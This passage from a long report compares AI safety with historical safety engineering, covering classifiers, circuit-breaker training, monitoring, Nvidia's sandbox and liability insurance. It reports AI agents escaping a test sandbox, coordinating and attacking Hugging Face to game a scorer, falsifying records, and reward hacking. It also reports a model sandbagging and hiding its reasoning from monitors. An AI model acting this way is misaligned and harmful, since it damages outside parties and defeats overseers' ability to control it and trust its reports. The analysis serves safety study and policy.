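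| 177 | 83% | 16% | 1.8% |

Steamboats on the western rivers exploded 177 times between 1837 and 1852, before Congress required proper inspections. Americans could learn from so many explosions because even the worst left the country able to build better boats.

Nobody knows *p*, the chance that an AI accident would be irrecoverable, and estimating it from experience would take many accidents. Even if *p* were 1 percent, there would be an 82 percent chance that none of the first 20 accidents was irrecoverable. Ruling out a *p* of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 accidents without an irrecoverable one, and ruling out 0.01 percent would take about 30,000.

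The chance will also probably change as AI becomes more capable. If *p* is 0.01 percent for the first ten accidents and 5 percent for the next ten, the overall risk is about 40 percent, and the first ten would have provided little evidence of it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk are guesses, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to reassuring and alarming estimates.

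We would be much safer if smaller accidents gave a warning before any irrecoverable one. A warning helps only if the smaller accident has the same cause as the later disaster and people act on it in time. New York ordered companies to bury their overhead wires years before one killed John Feeks. People who expect warnings from AI can point out that developers will build many weaker systems before a very powerful one, and some of these weaker systems will misbehave clumsily enough for everyone to notice. The usual answer is that a system intelligent enough to overpower us would also be intelligent enough to wait until it could succeed. The accidents of 2026 gave some warning, but they cannot show whether a more capable system would give one too.

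When both numbers are small, the overall risk is roughly *N* × *p*, so halving the number of accidents it takes to find a remedy helps about as much as halving the danger of each one. The compulsory accident reports that Narayanan and Kapoor favour could reduce *N* by letting every developer learn from one company's accident. Restricting what a system can reach would reduce *p*. If *p* is close to 100 percent for the most powerful systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, neither measure would help enough, which is why they want nobody to build those systems.

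### How people choose their comparisons

Reassuring histories usually cover technologies that are still in use, and boilers, wiring and browsers are still in use partly because they became safe enough. Leaded petrol and the CFC gases once used in refrigerators also worked well, but governments eventually banned them because petrol fumes spread lead, which harms children's brains, and CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Someone who started from those two cases would conclude that regulation matters much more.

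Nobody could write the history of a technology that had wiped out humanity, so our survival so far is weak evidence about the risk of extinction from technology. Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence, because people would be left to record them.

Hindsight also makes it look easy to tell real dangers from imaginary ones. Crawford describes a British commentator of the 1820s who thought 18 to 20 miles an hour was far too fast for a train and hoped Parliament would set a limit of eight or nine. He was wrong, but Americans who feared steamboat boilers in the same decade were right. Past false alarms show that people sometimes worry too much about new technology, but we cannot tell from them whether the worry about AI is another false alarm.

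Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The writers usually justified the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the strategic importance of both technologies, or the fact that both have peaceful and dangerous uses. But they chose very different parts of nuclear history. Some studied the years from 1938 to 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb might be possible but nobody had tested one. Others studied the Baruch Plan, a failed proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation. Those interested in safety rules for AI companies looked at the regulation of nuclear power stations. Hatz found that recent works relied more on later periods of nuclear history, and she suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can finish their studies. Her search covered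 only works that used the nuclear comparison, so it cannot show how many researchers considered and rejected it.

Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same history. Crawford uses nuclear power as a warning about excessive regulation, while several works in Hatz's review treat its safety rules as a model for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear power to argue that countries will not race to deploy unsafe AI, because accidents mainly hurt the country where they happen. The lessons drawn from boilers also differ. Leveson used them to warn programmers against trusting technology they did not understand, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use steamboats to show that regulation can stop companies from competing at the expense of safety.

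Hatz thinks comparisons can be useful even when the technologies are very different. Researchers learned something useful by asking whether AI needed its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They mostly concluded that copying it would not work, partly because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Comparisons can also give people concepts to think with and make bold proposals seem less strange.

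None of these uses requires AI to turn out as nuclear technology did. But a prediction that AI will become safe, as electricity did, is only as good as the match between the two technologies in causes of harm, speed of feedback, worst cases and incentives. Even a good match would leave the problems Hatz reports from the works she reviewed: each history happened only once, the records may be biased, and nobody can know what would have happened under different rules.

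## Safeguards for AI models and agents, 2024 to 2026

A fuse works because current is easy to measure, engineers know how much a wire can carry, the fuse does not depend on the equipment it protects, and cutting the power is usually safe. No widely used AI safeguard has all four advantages. Most are closer to antivirus software, since developers build them from samples of known harm and people try to get around them.

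### Looking for harm inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, which change as they pass through the model's layers. It has no single quantity like electrical current that rises whenever something goes wrong. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the representations that lead to harmful answers. They called the general approach "circuit breakers" because it interrupts the model while it is answering. They called their specific method "representation rerouting".

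The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy with two goals. One goal applies to examples of harmful answers. Training turns the new representation, *r*, away from the original one, *r₀*, by reducing

max(0, cos(r₀, r))

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The formula never goes below zero, so training does not push the representation past a right angle.

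The other goal is to keep the new representation close to the original for ordinary conversations and for requests that the model already refuses correctly. Training does this by reducing the distance between the two representations, ‖r₀ − r‖. It starts with all the weight on disrupting harmful answers and ends with the two goals weighted equally. If the training works, the model behaves normally on most requests, but a harmful answer breaks off or turns into nonsense.

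Zou and colleagues tested the method on two small models, under nine kinds of attack and under no attack at all.

| | Mistral 7B: before | After | Llama 3 8B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

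The averages fell by 87 and 90 percent, while scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1 percent. But Llama refused nearly three times as many ordinary requests as before. In a separate test of 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending fraudulent messages, an AI agent carried out more than 80 percent fewer requests with the method than without it.

An older defence shows why the researchers wanted to work inside the model. Its developers had trained a version of Mistral to resist one kind of attack. That attack then succeeded only 7.8 percent of the time, but another kind succeeded 68.7 percent of the time. A virus scanner can similarly miss a virus whose signature it lacks. Representation rerouting reduced the second attack's success rate to 17.5 percent without any training on that attack.

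The new method still depended on examples, but it used examples of harmful answers instead of attacks. It worked best on harms similar to those in its training set, and the researchers concentrated on conversations with a single request and reply. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later tested the method and found that the original paper may have overestimated its resistance to attack.

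### Classifiers and the threshold for danger

The AI safeguard most similar to signature scanning is the classifier, a separate model that reads a user's request, the AI system's answer or both, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The service blocks text that scores above a threshold. A classifier can recognise a familiar request in new words, whereas a signature matches only particular bytes. It is more likely to miss a kind of harm that its developers did not think of.

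Anthropic published results for such a system early in 2025. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version refused only 0.05 percent of them, and that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it. These figures come from the developer and mainly cover requests for help with weapons.

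When attacks are rare, a classifier with a low error rate can still block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A classifier that stops 95.6 percent of attacks and refuses 0.38 percent of harmless requests would stop 956 attacks and block about 38,000 harmless requests, or about 40 for every attack stopped. If it refused only 0.05 percent of harmless requests, it would block about 5,000. Arc-fault circuit interrupters had the same problem, because harmless arcing in vacuum cleaner motors could trip them.

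The attacker can also try again. If each new attack has a 4.4 percent chance of working, independently of the others, 50 attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A service can make this harder by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, a defence that electrical safety doesn't require.

A classifier also has no equivalent of the 12-ampere limit in the 1897 wiring code, which suited every wire of the same type. A nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a drug, so no threshold based on the words alone will be right for both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes one way to deal with this, which was to train its model GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company had flagged as high-risk. The threshold then depends on how well OpenAI judges its users, and a patient attacker can open a new account to try to escape the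 flag.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Representation rerouting changes the model itself, so it is less independent than a fuse, which is a separate piece of metal. Classifiers are more independent because they run separately from the model. Testing is the most common way to find out whether a model is safe. But unlike a boiler under inspection, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make the test a poor guide to its safety.

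In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of covert behaviour by AI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Special training reduced the rate of this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they did so. In one experimental training run, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

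If a model misbehaved in 10 percent of ordinary situations but only 1 percent of those it recognised as tests, the tests it recognised would understate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of ten.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the tests find | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

A suspicion rate of 20.6 percent distorts the results only modestly, but a rate of 90 percent would make the model seem five times safer than it is, even with its ordinary behaviour unchanged. Researchers can count only the cases in which the model writes down its suspicion, so the true rate may be higher than reported.

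### Reading a model's reasoning

Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of cheating or sabotage. This can catch a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. But the check depends on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may be inaccurate.

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical report, which describes a "substantial decrease". According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and includes less incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes do the same with sabotage.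 The company found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because a model can become less likely to misbehave and more able to hide it. But together they make the improvement harder to verify, because if the flags come partly from reading the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there will receive fewer of them.

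Astra also uses an unusual design, a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The model can then do more of its work in its representations, which people can't easily read. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping a model's reasoning readable. Fuse makers never faced this problem, because making a motor's current impossible to measure could not make the motor more efficient.

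### Stopping an agent

When a chatbot refuses a request, the result is usually safe, though a wrong refusal may matter to someone who needs medical information. An AI agent is harder to stop safely. If it is halfway through moving a company's records or paying its suppliers, an abrupt stop may leave the work in a worse state than finishing it or never starting.

Stopping an agent during a test is much less disruptive, but somebody has to decide to do it. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff should pause suspicious activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alarm. Both changes make the safeguard more like a fuse, which cuts the power without anyone having to judge whether the overload is serious.

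### Automated research on known failures

Once researchers can measure a failure, AI may help them reduce it quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, flattery, invented facts and harmful answers to disguised requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and testing them on a small model.

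Each problem had between three and five tests that the agents could use to measure progress. If a model starts with a score of *b* and reaches *s*, where a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap it has closed is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the gap. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40 percent. The agents therefore had to improve the result on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

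The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a further test for each problem that the agents had not seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unfair to the researchers, who had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also partly luck, because it was the best of about 150 attempts.

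This is good evidence for the view that engineers will fix AI. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and could attempt in days what might take a team months. If somebody can write good tests for a new fault, a partial remedy may now come much sooner than Dalziel's interrupter did after the first electrocutions.

Good tests are harder to write for some failures than for others, and nobody can yet write a reliable test for deception that depends on a model recognising when it is being tested. When the agents worked with only one test, their methods did not generalise. The agents also cheated in some runs, for example by imitating a test in the training data or concealing a forbidden step. A monitor examined 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded the 2.4 percent in which it found cheating, but it could have missed cheating it was unable to recognise.

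### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI's incident report traces the behaviour back to May. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. It had no direct internet access, but it could get software from a shared service inside OpenAI, and it tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through that service. Within days other agents were leaving notes for one another on the service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed.

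On 27 June a security alarm led staff to a test whose agents were misusing the service, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents got onto the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests on 20 July, after another alarm, and stopped them.

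The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent that could not solve a task honestly had a reason to look for another way to pass.

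METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did together. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents organised the work of others, and some took risks that would probably make them fail their own task, because the result would be useful to the group.

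The two reports give somewhat different motives for the attack. OpenAI says its agents were trying to find the solutions, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to produce the secret code that proved success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

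An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the evidence about motive, but METR also found that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and had joined anyway. About 7 percent of the records it examined contained small successful attempts to falsify what an agent had done. METR's account is limited because OpenAI chose the period investigated and could remove confidential material, and because there was so much to read that the investigators relied heavily on AI systems they describe as often unreliable.

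Other developers have had similar accidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, most of which attracted far less attention.

### Containment errors and systems that search for gaps

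These incidents can be read as ordinary mistakes in containment. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, connected them through a shared service and removed some of their safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises how many warnings the company missed. Any computer security team would know the remedies, which include tighter limits on network access, several independent barriers and a rule about who may stop a test. OpenAI found that agents became more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it gave them the instructions and software its customers use. It says its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack.

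The other way is to see the incident as a warning about systems that search for gaps. Unlike electric current, which flows through any open path, an agent can try one path, study the result and prepare another. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and agents found a new one a day after testing resumed. Their searching also had a cause in training, which better network settings would not remove. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a website that offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour had become more common during the training of the model that led the attack.

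The number of agents also mattered. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If 20,000 agents each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

Only one agent had to succeed, because it could tell the others. Hundreds then joined in, which is another reason to doubt Huang's idea that AI systems will watch one another.

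Both readings are partly right. The agents could reach Hugging Face in July because of the containment errors, and fixing one error was not enough because the agents were searching for flaws. The closest precedent is therefore computer security, where engineers have to assume that somebody will look for the flaw they missed. The comparison also fits a Press Trust of India report that an agent in training got past another network filter on 20 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI described its new protections.

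The July agents' behavior was easy to understand afterwards because they wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. A model with more control over its written reasoning might reveal much less to investigators.

### Nvidia's sandbox for agents

Nvidia announced its Open Agent Safety Platform at the end of September 2026. Its main part is OpenShell, free software that runs each agent in a sandbox. By default the agent has no access to anything, and the organisation using it grants permissions for the task. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* explains that a separate supervisor inspects the agent's outgoing requests and can let the agent read from an online service but not change anything there. OpenShell can also keep passwords outside the sandbox, so the agent can use a service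 without seeing them.

The second part, Sentry, runs on a separate Nvidia chip that the agent cannot reach. It monitors what the agent does and, according to Nvidia, can isolate the agent within milliseconds if it crosses a boundary.

Of the safeguards developers now use, Nvidia's OpenShell comes closest to a fuse. It checks actions, such as opening a file or contacting a website, which are much easier to observe than intentions. It sets explicit limits on those actions, and Nvidia says nothing the model writes can influence how OpenShell enforces them. "An agent cannot be expected to fully police its own behavior," Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters, according to Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog*.

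Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* says Nvidia calls OpenShell the "browser tab" model, meaning that each agent is confined like a web page in its own tab. The comparison works well for the barrier, since Chrome's sandbox also assumed that an attacker might take over whatever was inside. It works less well for the permissions, because a web page needs very little access to a computer and Google could write one set of rules for every page. People use agents to read private files, spend money and change records, and each organisation has to decide how much of this to allow.

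Republic World points out that the platform won't stop an agent from deceiving people or making mistakes, and that users must write the rules. An agent with permission to pay invoices can pay a false one without leaving its sandbox. If the rules are too strict, the agent will keep failing at useful work, and a busy employee may give it access to everything, as householders put pennies behind their fuses.

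Nvidia says the platform could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since bought. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* reports that Boitano qualified this with "from what we know". The claim is plausible but hard to assess. OpenAI's agents were in a sandbox without direct internet access, and they escaped through a flaw in a service they had permission to use. Nvidia's platform would have stopped them only if neither its supervisor nor any service it let them reach had such a flaw, or if Sentry had caught them in time.

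The reports on the launch cite no independent test of this. Anthropic, Microsoft and about a hundred other organisations supported the platform, but OpenAI, Google and Meta were not listed as supporters. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that Sentry runs only on Nvidia's servers for now, and that the company has given few details of how its rapid quarantine works. In one of its guides to running an agent in OpenShell, Nvidia tells people to use a fresh computer or virtual machine with no personal data, confidential information or sensitive passwords on it.

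## Who makes AI developers adopt safeguards: liability, insurance, audits and law in 2026

On 15 September 2026, two chief executives spoke from the same stage in San Francisco and disagreed about what would make AI developers careful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AI needed no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

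Huang gave his reasons in interviews over the following week. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the attack on Hugging Face had exposed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. He described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He said a company should not release a product it cannot control, and that if the labs cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*). In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he argued that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry are enough.

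He also supported outside safety auditors. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI labs put 80 percent into making their models more capable. He expects the labs to shift most of their effort to checking. But Nvidia has an unusually strong reason to check its work, because it cannot repair a flawed chip with a download after selling it.

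Nvidia, worth about $5.3 trillion, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Huang responds that the company's value depends on its customers using AI safely. Safety work could also increase Nvidia's sales. Huang thinks the computing power used for testing could grow tenfold.

Amodei had published an essay on 12 September calling for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. At the conference he compared AI to the car industry, suggesting that a carmaker whose competitor has had an accident should examine its own record, even if it believes that record is the best. Kelly (2026), in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, quotes him as wanting to "set standards for everyone".

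A slowdown that applied to everyone would suit Anthropic, because the company could spend more time on safety without losing customers to OpenAI. Established companies can also afford expensive rules more easily than new ones can. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown by asking when business leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But companies have often asked for rules they could accept. Steamboat owners wanted licensed engineers, and power companies wanted a single wiring code.

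### Pauses and a withdrawn pledge

More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. When Klein raised this with Huang, Huang replied that nobody was pushing the labs to release untested products.

The companies' actions in 2026 give each side some support. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training again, along with other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority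 in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No law required this restraint. Shelving a model costs a company sales, so Huang can fairly say that developers sometimes hold back a product that isn't ready. But the pauses followed accidents that alarmed the public, and they came while legislators were drafting bills. We cannot tell how much of the restraint came from the market and how much from fear of new law.

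Anthropic's earlier conduct supports the employees. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but withdrew that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A developer gives up much less by pausing some training for a few weeks than by stopping while a competitor continues.

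Suppose a long pause would save each of two competing companies $3 billion in expected accident losses. Pausing would cost a company $1 billion if its competitor also paused and $10 billion if the competitor carried on. Both companies would gain from pausing together, but neither would pause alone. An agreement between them might break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply. According to Dina, Huang told Klein that this was the first time he had known business leaders to seek exemptions from antitrust or product liability rules in order to slow down. A public rule that applied to both companies would avoid the antitrust problem.

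### What liability can and cannot do

Product liability mainly applies once a product has been supplied. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a decision not to release the model would not have prevented it. Hugging Face could still have sued for negligence, but the criminal law on unauthorised entry is hard to apply to this case. Prosecutors had to prove that Robert Morris intended his worm to enter other people's computers. OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, and a court cannot punish an AI agent.

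Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation give mixed results for the developer of a very powerful model. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had begun the attack.

The largest developers could pay for damage on that scale, but they might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, even though some are worth hundreds of billions of dollars on paper. Much of that value rests on investors' expectations of future profits, which would probably collapse after a disaster, when victims would need the money.

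Victims may also be unable to sue because they don't know who harmed them. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in but not who, and a less open developer might never have admitted it. A near miss is even less likely to lead to a large claim, because courts normally award damages only for harm that happened. Trout and colleagues mention a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to increase punitive damages in such cases. If there were 100 near misses for every $1 trillion disaster, an extra $10 billion in damages for each near miss would make developers pay for the full expected harm in advance. But nobody knows the real ratio, and a court would have to decide how close each accident had come to disaster.

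Regulation has a greater advantage over lawsuits in administrative cost for AI than it had for boilers or wiring. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so inspectors would have few places to visit, while a lawsuit might require reconstructing the actions of hundreds of AI agents from their records.

Liability is therefore reasonably well suited to ordinary accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's database, but poorly suited to catastrophes. However, Shavell's case for regulation assumes that regulators know which precautions work, and nobody fully knows that yet for AI.

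### How an insurer could price an AI agent

Insurance could make a company pay now for the risk of a future lawsuit. Trout and colleagues describe how this could work for businesses that use AI agents. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and several coauthors work for insurers, so they stand to gain from a larger market, but they are frank about the problems with insurance.

An insurer starts with the expected loss:

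expected loss = number of tasks × chance of a loss per task × average loss

Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year, and one in 100,000 causes a loss, averaging $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. To set the premium, the insurer adds its own costs and a charge for the risk that many customers will claim at once. A safeguard that halves the chance of a loss could save the customer about $100,000 a year in premiums, so the customer has a reason to buy it if it costs less than that.

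Because insurers have little claims history, Trout and colleagues want them to use tests to estimate the chance of a loss. Some tests would measure how an agent performs in its normal work. In others, called red teaming, experts would try to make it misbehave. Testers could also corrupt one agent in a group to see whether the fault spreads to the rest. But insurers would set the premium too low if a model behaved better when it recognised a test.

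Insurers could also reward simple limits on what an agent may do. Under the "rule of two", an agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important changes. For example, an agent that reads strangers' e-mails and can see customer records should not be able to send messages, so that hidden instructions in an e-mail cannot make it send the records to a thief.

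Insurers have usually checked such precautions with an annual questionnaire, which customers may misunderstand or answer dishonestly. Trout and colleagues prefer audits against detailed standards for agents. Some of these standards already require technical tests every quarter. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain offer to assess AI systems, but the national accreditation body has accredited few if any of them. An insurer has a reason to avoid bad auditors, because it pays the claims when they miss something. The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories had the same incentive.

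Their most encouraging precedent is anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began to pool confidential claims, study what went wrong and publish safer practices. Insurers gave discounts of 15 to 25 percent to doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment probably helped too. Their example linking the fall in electrical fires after 1996 to arc-fault interrupters is much weaker, because most older homes never had one.

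### What insurers cover and exclude

In March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risks. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of underwriters thought their customers managed these risks adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

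Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to remove generative AI from general liability cover using a standard form from the Insurance Services Office, which writes model policies for American insurers. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms. An exclusion makes a company bear its own AI losses, which may make it more careful, but the insurer then has no reason to inspect the system or pay for research.

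A few specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss from the CrowdStrike failure at $500 million, ten times that limit. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers work together. Insurers may not cooperate, because one that shares its claims data gives up an advantage over its competitors.

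### Why mills were easier to insure

A mill insurer could learn from the previous year's fires because the mills had changed little since. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. If that continues, the agents in use when a one-year policy ends will be able to complete tasks about eight times as long as those in use when it began.

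The available figures are also hard to interpret. From 2023 to 2025 an index of AI incidents doubled each year while an index of usage grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst losses, however, have been growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths, and a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature. The company said the statements had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

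Correlated losses are a bigger problem. A fire at one mill rarely spread to a mill in another town, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model. Three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of business use. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year.

| | Unrelated causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
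| Loss in most years | $70–130 million | Nothing |
| Loss in the worst year of a hundred | About $180 million | $10 billion |

The average is the same, but with a shared cause the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in a single year. It has to charge far more to hold that much in reserve, and its records will look excellent in the years before a loss bankrupts it. Edward Atkinson's mill insurers avoided crowded city districts for a similar reason.

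An insurer could exclude failures that begin in the underlying model and cover only the customer's own mistakes. It would then need detailed records to show whether the model or the customer caused a loss. The exclusion would also leave customers without cover for the failures they can do least about. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer only limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.

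### Nuclear liability

American nuclear power faced the same problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies refused to build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers now cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the reactor owners together cover about $13 billion more, and the government provides the final layer. The owners' share is roughly $140 million for each of the country's 90-odd reactors. If six AI companies shared the same sum, each would have to cover more than $2 billion.

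*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes and would have to buy insurance against them. Only developers would be liable, so victims could not sue their suppliers, such as Nvidia. Trout argues that the law should require insurance partly because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Even an overconfident developer would then have to pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate of that risk.

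The law would cap liability, but well above what a developer could pay by itself. Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful. But people who believe AI is advancing too fast may see that as a good reason to set the cap higher. The plan also needs insurers willing to sell the cover, and in 2026 the largest AI policies were for only $50 million.

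### Peer review after Three Mile Island

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, reactor owners realized that one careless company could destroy public confidence in all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. Members of the industry's mutual insurer have to join the institute, and good safety practice can reduce their premiums.

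The institute doesn't write laws, but it can put heavy pressure on its members. In one case it told a company's board and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission about warnings that managers had ignored, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. Serious accidents at American reactors have since become much rarer. But the Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, so the improvement is not all due to the institute.

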